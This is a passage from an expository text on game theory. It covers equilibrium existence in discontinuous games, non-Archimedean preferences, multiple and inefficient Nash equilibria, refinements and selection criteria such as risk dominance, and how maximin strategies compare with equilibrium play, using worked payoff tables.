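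Joint continuity is a much stronger condition than continuity in each variable separately. The function 2xy/(x² + y²), set to 0 at the origin, is continuous in each variable when the other is fixed. But it equals 1 everywhere else on the line x = y, so it jumps from 1 to 0 when x and y reach 0 together along that line. Sion could hold one player's strategy fixed while varying the other's. A proof based on best responses has to let all the strategies vary together, to show that a limit of best responses is itself a best response.

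### Prices and auctions

Many economic games violate joint continuity because a tiny change can decide who wins. A slightly higher bid can win an auction, and a slightly lower price can attract every customer. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, also gives the example of elections, where a politician's payoff jumps when a small policy change wins the last vote needed.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Each of 100 customers wants one unit and will pay up to £1. Each firm can supply 75 units, so the cheaper firm sells 75 and the other sells 25. At equal prices, each sells 50. If one firm charges 60p, the other earns £30 by charging the same and almost £45 by charging slightly less. It has no best response, because for any price cut, a smaller one would earn more.

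No pair of prices is an equilibrium. If the prices are equal and above zero, either firm gains by undercutting. If both are zero, either firm gains by charging £1 to the 25 customers the other cannot supply. If the prices differ, the cheaper firm can raise its price a little and still be cheaper.

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published theorems in 1986 that cover games like this one. Maskin, in *The Existence of Equilibrium with Price-Setting Firms*, states a special case for two players with compact, convex strategy sets and bounded payoffs. A mixed equilibrium exists if three further conditions hold, and the example meets them all:

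- Payoffs jump only where the firms' prices are equal.
- The sum of the payoffs never drops at a limit. Here the customers whom one firm loses go to the other at the same price, so the sum does not jump at all.
- A firm at a tie can do at least as well, in the limit, by approaching that price in a suitable way. Here it can approach from below.

We can find the equilibrium with the indifference rule. Each firm draws its price from the range between 33⅓p and £1, and the probability that the price is at most p pounds is

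F(p) = 3/2 − 1/(2p).

A firm that charges p sells 75 units with probability 1 − F(p) and 25 with probability F(p). Its average sales are 75 − 50F(p) = 25/p, so it earns £25 on average at every price in the range. At a price below the range, it earns less than £25 even if it sells all 75 units.

The condition on the sum can fail when firms have different costs and produce only what they sell, because a shift of customers towards the less efficient firm lowers total profit. Maskin dealt with this for firms whose costs rise ever faster with output. He altered the payoffs at ties, found an equilibrium of the altered game, and showed that it is also an equilibrium of the original.

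Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, replaced continuity with a condition called better-reply security. It requires that whenever the players' strategies approach a profile that is not an equilibrium and their payoffs approach some limit, some player has a strategy that earns strictly more than their limiting payoff, even if the others deviate slightly from that profile. A game that meets this condition has a pure equilibrium if the strategy sets are compact and convex and each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy.

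This covers the two firms if we remove the limits on supply. A firm making a profit can secure almost the same profit against small changes in its rival's price by cutting its own price slightly. Whenever one firm's profit drops at the limit of a sequence of prices, the other's rises. In equilibrium, both firms charge what the product costs them and make no profit. With the supply limits in place, quasi-concavity fails. If its rival charges 60p, a firm earns almost £45 by charging just below 60p, about £15 just above it and £25 at £1, so its profit falls and then rises again as it raises its price.

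Some standard games have an equilibrium but still fail the easily checked conditions for existence. In an example of Reny's, two bidders in a sealed-bid auction have private values drawn uniformly between 1 and 3, and the winner pays their own bid. Suppose each bids slightly less than 1 if their value is 2 or lower, and exactly 1 otherwise. As the lower bid approaches 1, each bidder's expected payoff approaches 5/8. But when both always bid 1, a coin toss decides the winner and each expects only 1/2. Both payoffs drop together because the bidder with the higher value is no longer more likely to win. The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, in which each bidder bids halfway between 1 and their own value.

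### When some outcomes outweigh any chance of others

Like a dislike of randomising, preferences that violate the Archimedean axiom of expected utility theory can leave even a finite game without an equilibrium. The axiom states that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone violates it if they would give up any amount of money for any reduction, however small, in the risk of death. A single number cannot represent such preferences. We need a list of numbers, compared in the way a dictionary orders words, so that a later number matters only when all the earlier ones are equal.

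Fishburn's *On the Foundations of Game Theory* showed that game theory does not work as well with such preferences, although several writers had assumed it would. One of his examples amounts to matching pennies in which Row cares first about the probability of winning and, only when that is equal, prefers to show heads. Column's preferences are the exact opposite. This game has no equilibrium. If Column shows heads at least half the time, Row's only best response is always to show heads, and Column then does better by always showing tails. If Column shows heads less than half the time, Row's only best response is always to show tails, and Column then does better by always showing heads.

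Both players still have a maximin strategy, which is to mix evenly, but these strategies are not best responses to each other. If Column mixes evenly, Row's chance of winning is ½ whatever Row does, so Row always shows heads.

An equilibrium would still exist if showing heads were worth a small amount ε to Row, with a win worth 1 and a loss 0. Column would show heads with probability (1 − ε)/2, which would make Row indifferent again. But if the preference only breaks ties, Column would need a probability that is below ½ by less than every positive number, and no such real number exists.

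In another of Fishburn's games, even the maximin strategy disappears. Each payoff is a pair of numbers, and the first takes priority:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If Row plays top with any positive probability a, Column must avoid left, and Row gets (0, 1 − a). Row's payoff improves as a falls towards zero. But if a is zero, Column can safely play left, and Row gets (0, 0). Row therefore has no best choice of a, because there is no smallest positive probability.

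Fishburn proved that if a finite zero-sum game with such preferences has equilibria, they still consist of maximin strategies and are still interchangeable. He expected readers who accept the Archimedean axiom to respond "so what". Everyday behaviour gives them some support, since people accept a tiny risk of death for a small convenience when they cross a road to buy a coffee. In *Non-Archimedean Zero-Sum Games*, Cococcioni, Fiaschi and Lambertini (2021) proposed a way to solve zero-sum games with infinite or infinitesimal payoffs. In the matching pennies example, also allowing infinitesimal probabilities would give Column the missing probability.

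## What Nash's theorem does not guarantee

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, but not that its equilibria have the other properties found in two-player zero-sum games. In those games, all equilibria give the same payoffs, the players can safely pick their strategies from different equilibria, and no other outcome is better for both players. Together, six small games in Nash's 1951 paper show that each of these properties can fail when the players' interests are not strictly opposed.

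### Several equilibria with different payoffs

In Nash's fifth example, the players prefer different equilibria:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **b** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Both (a, α) and (b, β) are equilibria, because a player who alone departs from either does worse. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If Row plays a with probability p, Column earns an average of 3p − 1 from α and 1 − 5p from β, which are equal when p = 1/4. By a similar calculation, Row is indifferent when Column plays α with probability 3/8. Each player then averages −1/4, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium.

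Row's equilibrium payoff can therefore be 2, 1 or −1/4, so the game has no single value for Row. Equilibrium strategies are not interchangeable either. If Row plays b hoping for (b, β) while Column plays α hoping for (a, α), they get −4 and −1. If each plays for the equilibrium the other prefers, they get −1 and −4. Advising Row to "play an equilibrium strategy" does not help, because a, b and a mixture of the two all qualify.

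This can happen even when the players' interests are identical. In Nash's third example, both players get 1 from (a, α) or (b, β) and −10 from the other two cells. The two pure equilibria are equally good, but the players still lose 10 each if they aim at different ones. In the third equilibrium, each player chooses between the two strategies with equal probability and gets −4.5 on average.

Even when equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, different equilibria can give a player different payoffs. In the fourth example, Row gets 1 if Column plays α and 0 if Column plays β, while Column gets 1 if Row plays a and 0 if Row plays b. Neither player can affect their own payoff, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and each player's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 1.

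### Solvable and strongly solvable games

Nash called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that if each player picks a strategy from any equilibrium, the result is also an equilibrium. Every two-player zero-sum game is solvable, and so is every game with only one equilibrium. The fourth example is solvable, but the third and fifth are not.

A solvable game is strongly solvable if an equilibrium remains an equilibrium whenever one player switches to a strategy that earns that player the same payoff. Matching pennies is not strongly solvable, because Row can switch from an even mix to always showing heads without changing Row's payoff, but the result is no longer an equilibrium.

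Every strongly solvable game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. To find one, we can start from any equilibrium and replace each player's strategy in turn with one of the pure strategies it uses. Each replacement earns that player the same, so by strong solvability the result is still an equilibrium. A zero-sum game can therefore be strongly solvable only if it has a saddle point in pure strategies, but having one is not enough. For example, when Column sees Row's coin before choosing, Row's choice of heads and Column's strategy "do the opposite" form a saddle point. Column would earn just as much against heads by always showing tails, but Row would then switch to tails, so the game is not strongly solvable.

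For unsolvable games, Nash defined a sub-solution as a set of interchangeable equilibria that cannot be enlarged. The fifth example has three sub-solutions, each containing one equilibrium, so the players still have to choose among them.

### Equilibria that are worse for everyone

Nash's second example, introduced at the start of the report, is a prisoner's dilemma in which b dominates a and β dominates α. The only equilibrium is (b, β), and the game is strongly solvable, so the players can easily work out what to do. But each gets −1 at the equilibrium, when both could get 1 from (a, α). Starting from (a, α), either player could gain 9 by switching alone, but the other would lose 11. In a two-player zero-sum game, no equilibrium can be worse for both players than some other outcome, because anything that raises one player's payoff lowers the other's.

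Mixed equilibria are often inefficient for a different reason. In the fifth example's mixed equilibrium, Row is indifferent between a and b, so a small change in Row's probabilities has almost no effect on Row's average payoff but can raise Column's. Column can do the same for Row. If Row plays a with probability 0.2 instead of 0.25, and Column plays α with probability 0.325 instead of 0.375, Row's average rises from −0.25 to −0.03 and Column's rises from −0.25 to −0.13.

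According to van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), Pradeep Dubey showed in 1986 that generically all Nash equilibria are inefficient. In finite games, some pure equilibria are exceptions. In the fifth example, (a, α) gives Column the highest payoff in the table, and would still do so if all the payoffs changed slightly.

### Zero-sum games with three players

Requiring the payoffs to add up to zero does not solve these problems if there are more than two players. We can take any two-player game and add a third player who has only one strategy and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did this in their 1944 book. In the fifth example, the third player gets −3 in the two pure equilibria and 5 in the other two cells. The game is now zero-sum, but the third player makes no decisions, so Row and Column face the same choices and have the same three equilibria.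 Three-player zero-sum games can therefore have any of the difficulties found in two-player games in general.

Inefficiency takes a different form if we add a passive player to the prisoner's dilemma. That player gets 2 in the equilibrium and −2 at (a, α), and so gains what Row and Column lose.

If the third player does make decisions, two players can also combine against one. Suppose three people each show heads or tails on a coin. If one coin differs from the other two, its owner pays 1 to each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays. When two players independently mix evenly between heads and tails, the remaining player loses 2 a quarter of the time and wins 1 half the time, whichever side they show. It is therefore an equilibrium for all three to mix this way, and each player's average payoff is zero.

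Now suppose two of the players agree to always show heads while the third continues to mix evenly. The third player is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. The third player could stop the losses by always showing heads, but the other two can prevent this by secretly agreeing on a random side before each round. The third player then loses an average of 1 per round with any strategy.

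In 1959, Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as one in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. But many games, including the prisoner's dilemma, have none.

### How many equilibria to expect

Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that almost every finite game has a finite and odd number of equilibria. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero if we draw all the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution. Harsanyi (1973) gave another proof in *Oddness of the number of equilibrium points*.

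Harsanyi replaced each player's payoff with

(1 − t) × (original payoff) + t × (sum of the logarithms of the player's own probabilities),

where t is a number from 0 to 1. When t = 1, only the logarithms matter. Their sum is highest when the probabilities are equal, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to mix evenly. As t falls to 0, the game gradually turns back into the original, and its equilibria trace out curves.

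These curves cannot stop partway. While t is positive, they cannot reach a profile in which some pure strategy has probability zero, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Every curve that ends therefore ends at either the even mix, where t = 1, or an equilibrium of the original game, where t = 0. Harsanyi showed that in almost all games, exactly one curve ends at each of these points. The curve from the even mix leads to one equilibrium of the original game, and the other curves join the remaining equilibria in pairs, so the number of equilibria is odd. In the fifth example, the curve from the even mix leads to (a, α), and another curve joins (b, β) to the mixed equilibrium.

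A game can have many equilibria. In almost all cases, a game with k ≥ 2 pure equilibria also has at least k − 1 mixed ones. A game with three players and two pure strategies each can have nine equilibria, and *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* (Turocy, 2016) uses such a game that still has nine after small changes in its payoffs.

The theorem also shows how rare interchangeability is. Nash proved that each player's equilibrium strategies in a solvable game form a convex set, which must contain either one point or infinitely many. Almost all games have finitely many equilibria, so almost all solvable games have exactly one.

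Games with several moves are often exceptions to the theorem because different plans can lead to the same ending. The payoff table then contains ties, which remain even if we change the payoffs of the endings. *Oddness of the number of Nash equilibria* (Bich and Fixary, 2024) extends the theorem in another direction, to large classes of games with polynomial payoff functions.

### Ruling out implausible equilibria

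Nash's sixth example has two equilibria, so it is also an exception:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(b, β) is an equilibrium because neither player can get more than 0 by changing strategy alone. But if Row thinks there is any chance that Column will play α, Row should play a. Nash called (b, β) an example of instability.

Game theorists have proposed many refinements, which are stricter definitions of equilibrium that exclude cases like this. One of the best known comes from Selten (1974), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*. It treats perfect rationality as the limit of a situation in which players occasionally make mistakes, as if their hands trembled. For a payoff table, a profile s is trembling-hand perfect if there is a sequence of profiles approaching s such that

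- every player uses every pure strategy with positive probability in each profile of the sequence
- each player's strategy in s is a best response to every profile in the sequence.

In the sixth example, Column plays α with some positive probability ε at each step of any such sequence. Row then earns ε from a and 0 from b, so b is not a best response. Only (a, α) is trembling-hand perfect. Selten proved that every finite game in which players remember what they have known and done has at least one such equilibrium.

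The definition requires only that some pattern of mistakes supports the equilibrium, and the pattern may be implausible. Suppose we give each player a third strategy in the sixth example:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −2, −3 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −3 |
| **c** | −3, −2 | −3, −1 | −3, −3 |

Adding c and γ makes (b, β) trembling-hand perfect, although they should make no difference because b dominates c and β dominates γ. If Column plays γ by mistake more often than α, Row does better with b than with a. Likewise, Column does better with β than with α if Row plays c by mistake more often than a. Roger Myerson pointed out this weakness in 1978 and proposed treating mistakes as far less likely when they reduce a player's payoff more. When Row plays b, Column gets 3 less from γ than from β but the same from α as from β, so Myerson's definition excludes (b, β).

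In games with several moves, some equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. In a business version of an example from van Damme, a firm decides whether to enter a town where a chain store already operates. If the firm enters, the store either fights it with low prices or accepts it.

| | Store: fight | Store: accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm: stay out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Firm: enter** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

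One equilibrium is for the firm to enter and the store to accept. In another, the store plans to fight and the firm stays out. As long as the firm believes the plan, the store never has to carry it out. But if the firm did enter, the store would get 0 by fighting and 1 by accepting, so the firm has no good reason to believe the plan.

Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 to exclude such threats. A subgame is a part of a game that we can treat as a separate game, such as the store's decision after the firm enters. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never reach. Here, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for the firm to enter and the store to accept. In games of perfect information, backward induction finds the subgame perfect equilibria.

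Refinements cannot change the value of a two-player zero-sum game, and Sorin describes questions of this kind as trivial or vacuous there.

Selten himself found a difficulty with backward induction in 1978. Suppose the store has branches in 20 towns and faces a different firm in each, one after another. In the last town it will accept entry, since it has nobody left to deter. Fighting in the 19th town therefore cannot influence what happens in the last, so the store will accept entry in the 19th too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, so every firm enters and the store earns 20 in total. If it fought the first three firms and this deterred the other 17, it would earn 51. According to van Damme, even people who accept the logic of backward induction remain unconvinced and would not follow it here.

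The disagreement is about what to expect from someone who has already departed from the theory. Even after the store has fought in five towns, backward induction predicts that it will accept the sixth firm's entry. Philip Reny argued that once one player has made an irrational move, the players can no longer assume that the others are rational. Aumann defended the method by proving, in 1995, that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction in games of perfect information. Others changed the game by adding a tiny chance that the store prefers to fight. When many towns remain, the store then does best to act as if it has that preference, and the firms stay out.

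Subgame perfection and trembling hands can also leave in equilibria that seem unreasonable. In another of van Damme's examples, Row can take 2, which leaves Column with 0, or can decline and play this game:

| | Column: yield | Column: insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: insist** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: yield** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium, which passes both tests, Row takes the 2 because Column would insist. But if Row declines the 2, Column can infer that Row is hoping for 3, the only payoff above 2 that Row can get. Column should then yield, and if Row foresees this, Row should decline. This reasoning, which interprets a past move as part of a sensible plan, is called forward induction.

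### Choosing among the equilibria that remain

No refinement based on mistakes can choose between the pure equilibria in Nash's fifth example. In each one, a player who switches loses a definite amount, so sufficiently rare mistakes by the other player don't make switching worthwhile. Harsanyi and Selten therefore tried, in a 1988 book, to construct a theory that selects a single equilibrium in every game.

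One of their criteria is risk dominance. In a game with two players and two pure strategies each, we calculate what each player would lose by deviating alone from each pure equilibrium, and multiply the two players' losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In the fifth example, Row would lose 5 and Column 6 by leaving (a, α), and Row would lose 3 and Column 2 by leaving (b, β). The products are 30 and 6, so (a, α) is risk dominant. Changing the unit of one player's utility multiplies both products by the same number, so it does not affect which equilibrium is risk dominant.

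Aiming at (b, β) is riskier than aiming at (a, α) because each player needs more confidence in the other. Row should play a if Column will play α with a probability of at least 3/8, and Column should play α if Row will play a with a probability of at least 1/4. The corresponding thresholds for b and β are 5/8 and 3/4. Nash remarked, without giving details, that tests of this game showed a tendency towards (a, α).

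Risk dominance can conflict with the players' shared interests. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, which makes it payoff dominant. But the product of losses is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare, so hunting hare is risk dominant. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if a hunter is at least two-thirds sure that the other will do the same.

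Talking beforehand may not help. Aumann pointed out that each hunter wants the other to hunt stag whatever he plans to hunt himself, because a hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts stag and only 2 otherwise. A promise to hunt stag is therefore no evidence that the speaker will do it. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in such conflicts, but admitted that their arguments were not compelling. In 1995, Harsanyi proposed a new theory that does not compare the equilibria's payoffs.

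Hans Carlsson and van Damme gave an argument for risk dominance in 1993. Suppose a hare hunter gets x if the other hunter also hunts hare and x + 1 if the other hunts stag. In the table, x is 2. Each hunter observes x with a small error. If x is above 3, hunting hare is better whatever the other does. A hunter who observes a number slightly below 3 knows that the other may have observed one above 3, which is a reason to hunt hare too. The same reasoning then applies to a hunter who observes a slightly lower number, and so on downwards. Similar reasoning in favour of stag works upwards from 0, below which hunting stag is always better.

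The two meet at x = 1.5. A hunter who observes 1.5 thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal, so the stag is worth 2 on average and the hare is worth 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Both should therefore hunt hare when x = 2. This conclusion requires the hunters to be at least slightly uncertain about the payoffs. If both know x exactly and each knows that the other does, the reasoning cannot begin.

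Payoff dominance has its own problems with three players. Van Damme describes a game in which the third player can end play at once, giving everyone 1. Otherwise, Row and Column each choose a or b. If both choose a, all three players get 2. If both choose b, Row and Column get 3 and the third player gets 0. If they choose differently, everyone gets 0. It is an equilibrium for the third player to continue and for Row and Column to play a, and everyone prefers this to ending the game. But once the game continues, Row and Column would both gain by switching to b together. If they can talk privately, the third player has good reason to end the game.

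Selection can also conflict with refinement. Harsanyi and Selten required the solution of a game to depend only on its mathematical structure, not on how the players came to play it. The game that follows when Row declines the 2 is symmetric between the players, so Harsanyi and Selten selected its symmetric mixed equilibrium. That equilibrium is worth only 3/4 to each player, so Row should take the 2. Under forward induction, Row should decline it, because the refusal is evidence about what Row will do next. In 1996, Norde and colleagues raised an axiomatic objection to both refinement and selection.

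In larger games, even the meaning of riskiness is unsettled. Harsanyi and Selten extended risk dominance with a procedure that starts from the players' initial expectations and adjusts them until they form an equilibrium. Under this definition, one equilibrium can risk dominate a second, and the second a third, without the first dominating the third. The definition can also select a different equilibrium from the argument based on small errors. Suppose each of three hunters gets x for hunting hare, and for hunting stag gets 1 if all three hunt it and 0 otherwise. Harsanyi and Selten's definition selects the stag equilibrium if (1 − x)² > x, or x below about 0.38, while the argument from small errors selects it only if x is below 1/3.

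Even when payoff dominance and risk dominance select the same equilibrium, people may not play it. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment in which only half the subjects chose the strategy belonging to such an equilibrium.

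## Guarantee or equilibrium when interests are not opposed

In a two-player zero-sum game, players choose from the same set of strategies whether they want to get the best guarantee, take part in an equilibrium, or only keep the opponent's payoff low. In other games, these three aims can lead to three different strategies.

### Protecting oneself and limiting the other player

A maximin strategy guarantees a player's security level, and the player needs only their own payoffs to find one. A minimax strategy keeps the opponent's best attainable payoff as low as possible, and finding one requires only the opponent's payoffs.

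Maximin and minimax strategies differ in the game between the firm and the chain store. Accepting entry is the store's maximin strategy because it guarantees the store 1, whereas fighting could leave it with 0. Fighting is a minimax strategy because it limits the firm to 1, which the firm gets by staying out, while accepting allows the firm to get 3.

The firm's maximin strategy is to stay out, which guarantees it a payoff of 1. This protects the firm from a store that would give up its own payoff to fight. In a zero-sum game, such caution is reasonable because whatever hurts one player helps the other. Here, staying out means giving up a payoff of 3.

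The minimax theorem still applies to each player's security level in such games. Row's security level is the most Row could guarantee against an opponent who cared only about lowering Row's payoff. That hypothetical game is zero-sum, so Row's security level is also the lowest cap Column could impose on Row's payoff. Column's security level comes from a separate hypothetical game based on Column's payoffs.

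### Why equilibrium pays at least the security level

Let (x, y) be an equilibrium, let v be Row's security level, and let m be one of Row's maximin strategies. Row earns at least as much with x as with m against y, because x is a best response to y. Since m earns at least v against anything,

Row's payoff from (x, y) ≥ Row's payoff from (m, y) ≥ v.

The same argument works for every player in a game of any size.

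Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, derive a companion result for minimax strategies. If Row plays one, Column gets at most its security level, and therefore no more than in any equilibrium. So if both players use minimax strategies to limit each other's payoffs, neither does better than in any equilibrium.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe the first inequality as a standard reason to prefer equilibrium strategies to maximin ones, but Row gets the equilibrium payoff only if Column also plays the equilibrium. A maximin strategy gives Row at least v whatever Column does, and often more. An equilibrium strategy can also earn less than v. In Nash's fifth example, players who aim at different pure equilibria can end up with −4 and −1, although each could have guaranteed −1/4.

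### Aumann and Maschler's game

In some games, the equilibrium pays no more than the guarantee. Sorin discusses one from Aumann and Maschler:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium, so both players must mix. If Row plays T with probability p, Column earns 1 − p from L and p from R, which are equal when p = 1/2. If Column plays L with probability q, Row earns 2q from T and 1 − q from B, which are equal when q = 1/3. In the only equilibrium, Row averages 2/3 and Column averages 1/2.

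To find Row's maximin strategy, we use Row's payoffs instead of Column's. Row earns 2p against L and 1 − p against R, and the lower of these is highest when p = 1/3.

| Row's strategy | Payoff against L | Payoff against R |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: T with probability 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Maximin: T with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Row can therefore guarantee 2/3, which equals its average payoff in equilibrium, while its equilibrium strategy guarantees only 1/2. Column can likewise guarantee 1/2 by playing L half the time, but its equilibrium strategy guarantees only 1/3.

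Row's equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy. Column's equilibrium payoff is the most Column can get against it, so whenever that payoff equals Column's security level, Row is holding Column's payoff as low as possible. Row could therefore choose the same strategy purely to limit Column, even though Row gains nothing from doing so.

Harsanyi called games like this unprofitable. In his 1964 example, Row gets 1.5 in equilibrium and can guarantee the same amount with a maximin strategy. But Row's equilibrium strategy yields only 0.4 if Column always plays one particular strategy, and in equilibrium Column could switch to that strategy without lowering its own payoff.

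According to Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), Harsanyi held in 1966 that players should use their maximin strategies in such games. Aumann and Maschler wrote in 1972 that they did not know what to recommend, though maximin strategies seemed preferable. Aumann was firmer in 1985, writing that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted in Hargreaves Heap and Seven).

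The obvious objection to recommending safe play to both players is that each could then do better by deviating. When both play safe, Column plays L half the time, so Row could earn 1 instead of 2/3 by always playing T. Row plays T a third of the time, so Column could earn 2/3 instead of ½ by always playing L. If both deviate this way, Row gets 2 and Column gets 0.

This reply is decisive against maximin as a prediction of what two players will do when each correctly foresees the other's strategy. It is a weaker objection to maximin as advice to Row. The maximin strategy still earns Row exactly 2/3 if Column knows Row is using it, so Row loses nothing by being predictable. Always playing T might earn 1, but it earns 0 if Column plays R.

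There is little reason to play the equilibrium strategy either. It is a best response only if Column plays L exactly a third of the time, and then every other strategy is a best response too, including the safe one. Sorin finds no strong argument for the equilibrium strategies when people play this game once, and says that something like a unique best response would be needed to enforce them.

A player with a definite belief about the opponent could compare the two strategies directly. Pruzhansky (2013), in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games*, argues that such beliefs may favour maximin strategies more often than equilibrium ones. Whether they do depends on the game. Here, the maximin strategy earns Row more if Column plays L less than a third of the time, and the equilibrium strategy earns more if Column plays L more often. In either case, a pure strategy would earn Row more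 than both.

Ismail found a different weakness in the case for playing safe. He gave each player in a similar game an additional strategy, which he called a trick. In Aumann and Maschler's game, a player who used the trick would get 0, and an opponent who did not use it would get −ε, where ε is tiny. The trick would become each player's only maximin strategy, because it guarantees 0 and every other strategy risks a loss. The original equilibrium would still be an equilibrium, since switching to the trick would lower a player's payoff from 2/3 or 1/2 to 0.

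Playing T a third of the time still earns Row 2/3 unless Column uses the trick, which Column has little reason to do. But if Row relies on Column not using it, Row is predicting Column's behaviour as well as looking for the best guarantee.

### When the guarantee equals the equilibrium payoff

*Some interesting properties of maximin strategies* (Pruzhansky, 2011) gives fairly general conditions under which maximin strategies guarantee the equilibrium payoff in games with completely mixed equilibria, where every player uses every pure strategy with positive probability. In such games with two players, Row's security level equals Row's equilibrium payoff exactly when Row has a mixed strategy that earns the same against every column.

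To see why, let y be Column's equilibrium strategy. Row uses every row in equilibrium, so every row earns e against y, and so does every mixture of rows. If some mixture earns the same against every column, that amount must be e, and Row can guarantee it. Conversely, suppose a mixture guarantees e. It earns at least e against every column and exactly e on average against y. Since y uses every column, the mixture must earn exactly e against each one.

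The condition fails if we change Row's payoffs in Aumann and Maschler's game to 4 and 0 in the top row and 3 and 1 in the bottom. Both players now mix evenly in equilibrium, and Row gets 2. But Row does better against L than against R with either row, so no mixture of rows gives the same payoff against both columns. Row can guarantee at most 1, by always playing B, the bottom row.

In experiments, people follow neither recommendation closely. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested two unprofitable games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game, and which one did better depended on the risk. The tension between them persisted throughout the experiment. The results support Aumann's doubt that players would use equilibrium strategies, but not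 the further claim that they would play maximin instead.

A later experiment, *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, let subjects choose their own probabilities in a game where each player had two strategies. Both their probabilities and the resulting play were far from the maximin and Nash equilibrium strategies. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but less often make those that would lower their payoff more, predicted their average choices well.

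### When mutual caution beats equilibrium

In unprofitable games, playing safe at best ties with equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that two maximin players can sometimes both do strictly better than in any equilibrium. Their first example is a symmetric game with these payoffs:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **y** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **z** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

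In the only equilibrium, each player chooses x half the time, and y and z a quarter of the time each. Against this mixture, x earns 3.5 + 2.25 + 0 = 5.75, y earns 2 + 2 + 1.75 = 5.75, and z earns 4 + 1 + 0.75 = 5.75.

The only maximin strategy never uses x. It plays y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8, which earns 5.5 against x, 6.5 against y and 5.5 against z. The guarantee is therefore 5.5, less than the equilibrium payoff, as the inequality allows. But when both players use this strategy, each faces an opponent who plays y with probability 5/8, and averages

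5/8 × 6.5 + 3/8 × 5.5 = 6.125.

The gain over 5.75 comes from the other player's caution, which happens to be good for both, rather than from the guarantee. This example refutes the claim, called well known in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (Ismail, 2022), that maximin strategies can never be better for both players than an equilibrium.

Minimax strategies do badly here. Each player limits the other to 5.5 by choosing x and z with probability 1/2 each, but if both do this, they average only 4.5.

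Hargreaves Heap and Seven use the example against an evolutionary argument, which they trace to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that people who follow rules other than maximising will fall behind and disappear. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 5.75 and the equilibrium player gets 5.625. In a population where a share s plays maximin, the rest play the equilibrium strategy, and players meet at random, maximin players average 5.75 + 0.375s and equilibrium players average 5.75 − 0.125s. The maximin players therefore do better on average whenever s is above zero.

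That comparison leaves out players who respond to what others are doing. Against a maximin opponent, always playing y earns 7.625, so people who did this would soon outperform both groups. Mutual caution is no more stable here than mutual cooperation is in the prisoner's dilemma. Eilon (1973) made the related point in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* that players need restraint and cooperation to benefit from strategies that yield higher payoffs than maximin.

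Changing the payoffs can also reverse the ranking without changing anyone's incentives. Suppose each player in the example gains an extra 3.5 whenever the other plays x and loses 1 whenever the other plays y. Neither player can affect their own bonus or penalty, so all best responses and the equilibrium stay the same. The maximin strategy changes to always playing y, which gives each player 7 if both use it. The equilibrium now gives each player 7.25, so it is better for both.

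We can also use bonuses and penalties to make each player's security level equal their payoff in any chosen equilibrium of a finite two-player game. Let e be Row's payoff in the equilibrium, and let b be a pure best response of Row's to Column's equilibrium strategy. In each column, we add the same number to all of Row's payoffs, chosen so that b earns e. These numbers average zero under Column's equilibrium strategy, so the equilibrium still pays Row e. Row can now guarantee e by playing b, and cannot guarantee more because no strategy earns more than e against Column's equilibrium strategy. We then do the same for Column.

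In some games, both players do better under mutual maximin than in any equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that, for given numbers of strategies, these games form a nonempty open set exactly when both players have at least two pure strategies and at least one has three. Under these conditions, each such game keeps the property if all its payoffs change slightly, and drawing the payoffs at random from a normal distribution produces such a game with positive probability.

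When each player has only two strategies, there is less room to gain from the other's caution. In Aumann and Maschler's game, for example, each player's maximin strategy earns the same payoff whatever the opponent plays, so neither benefits if the other is cautious. In the larger example, a maximin player earns more against y than against x or z.

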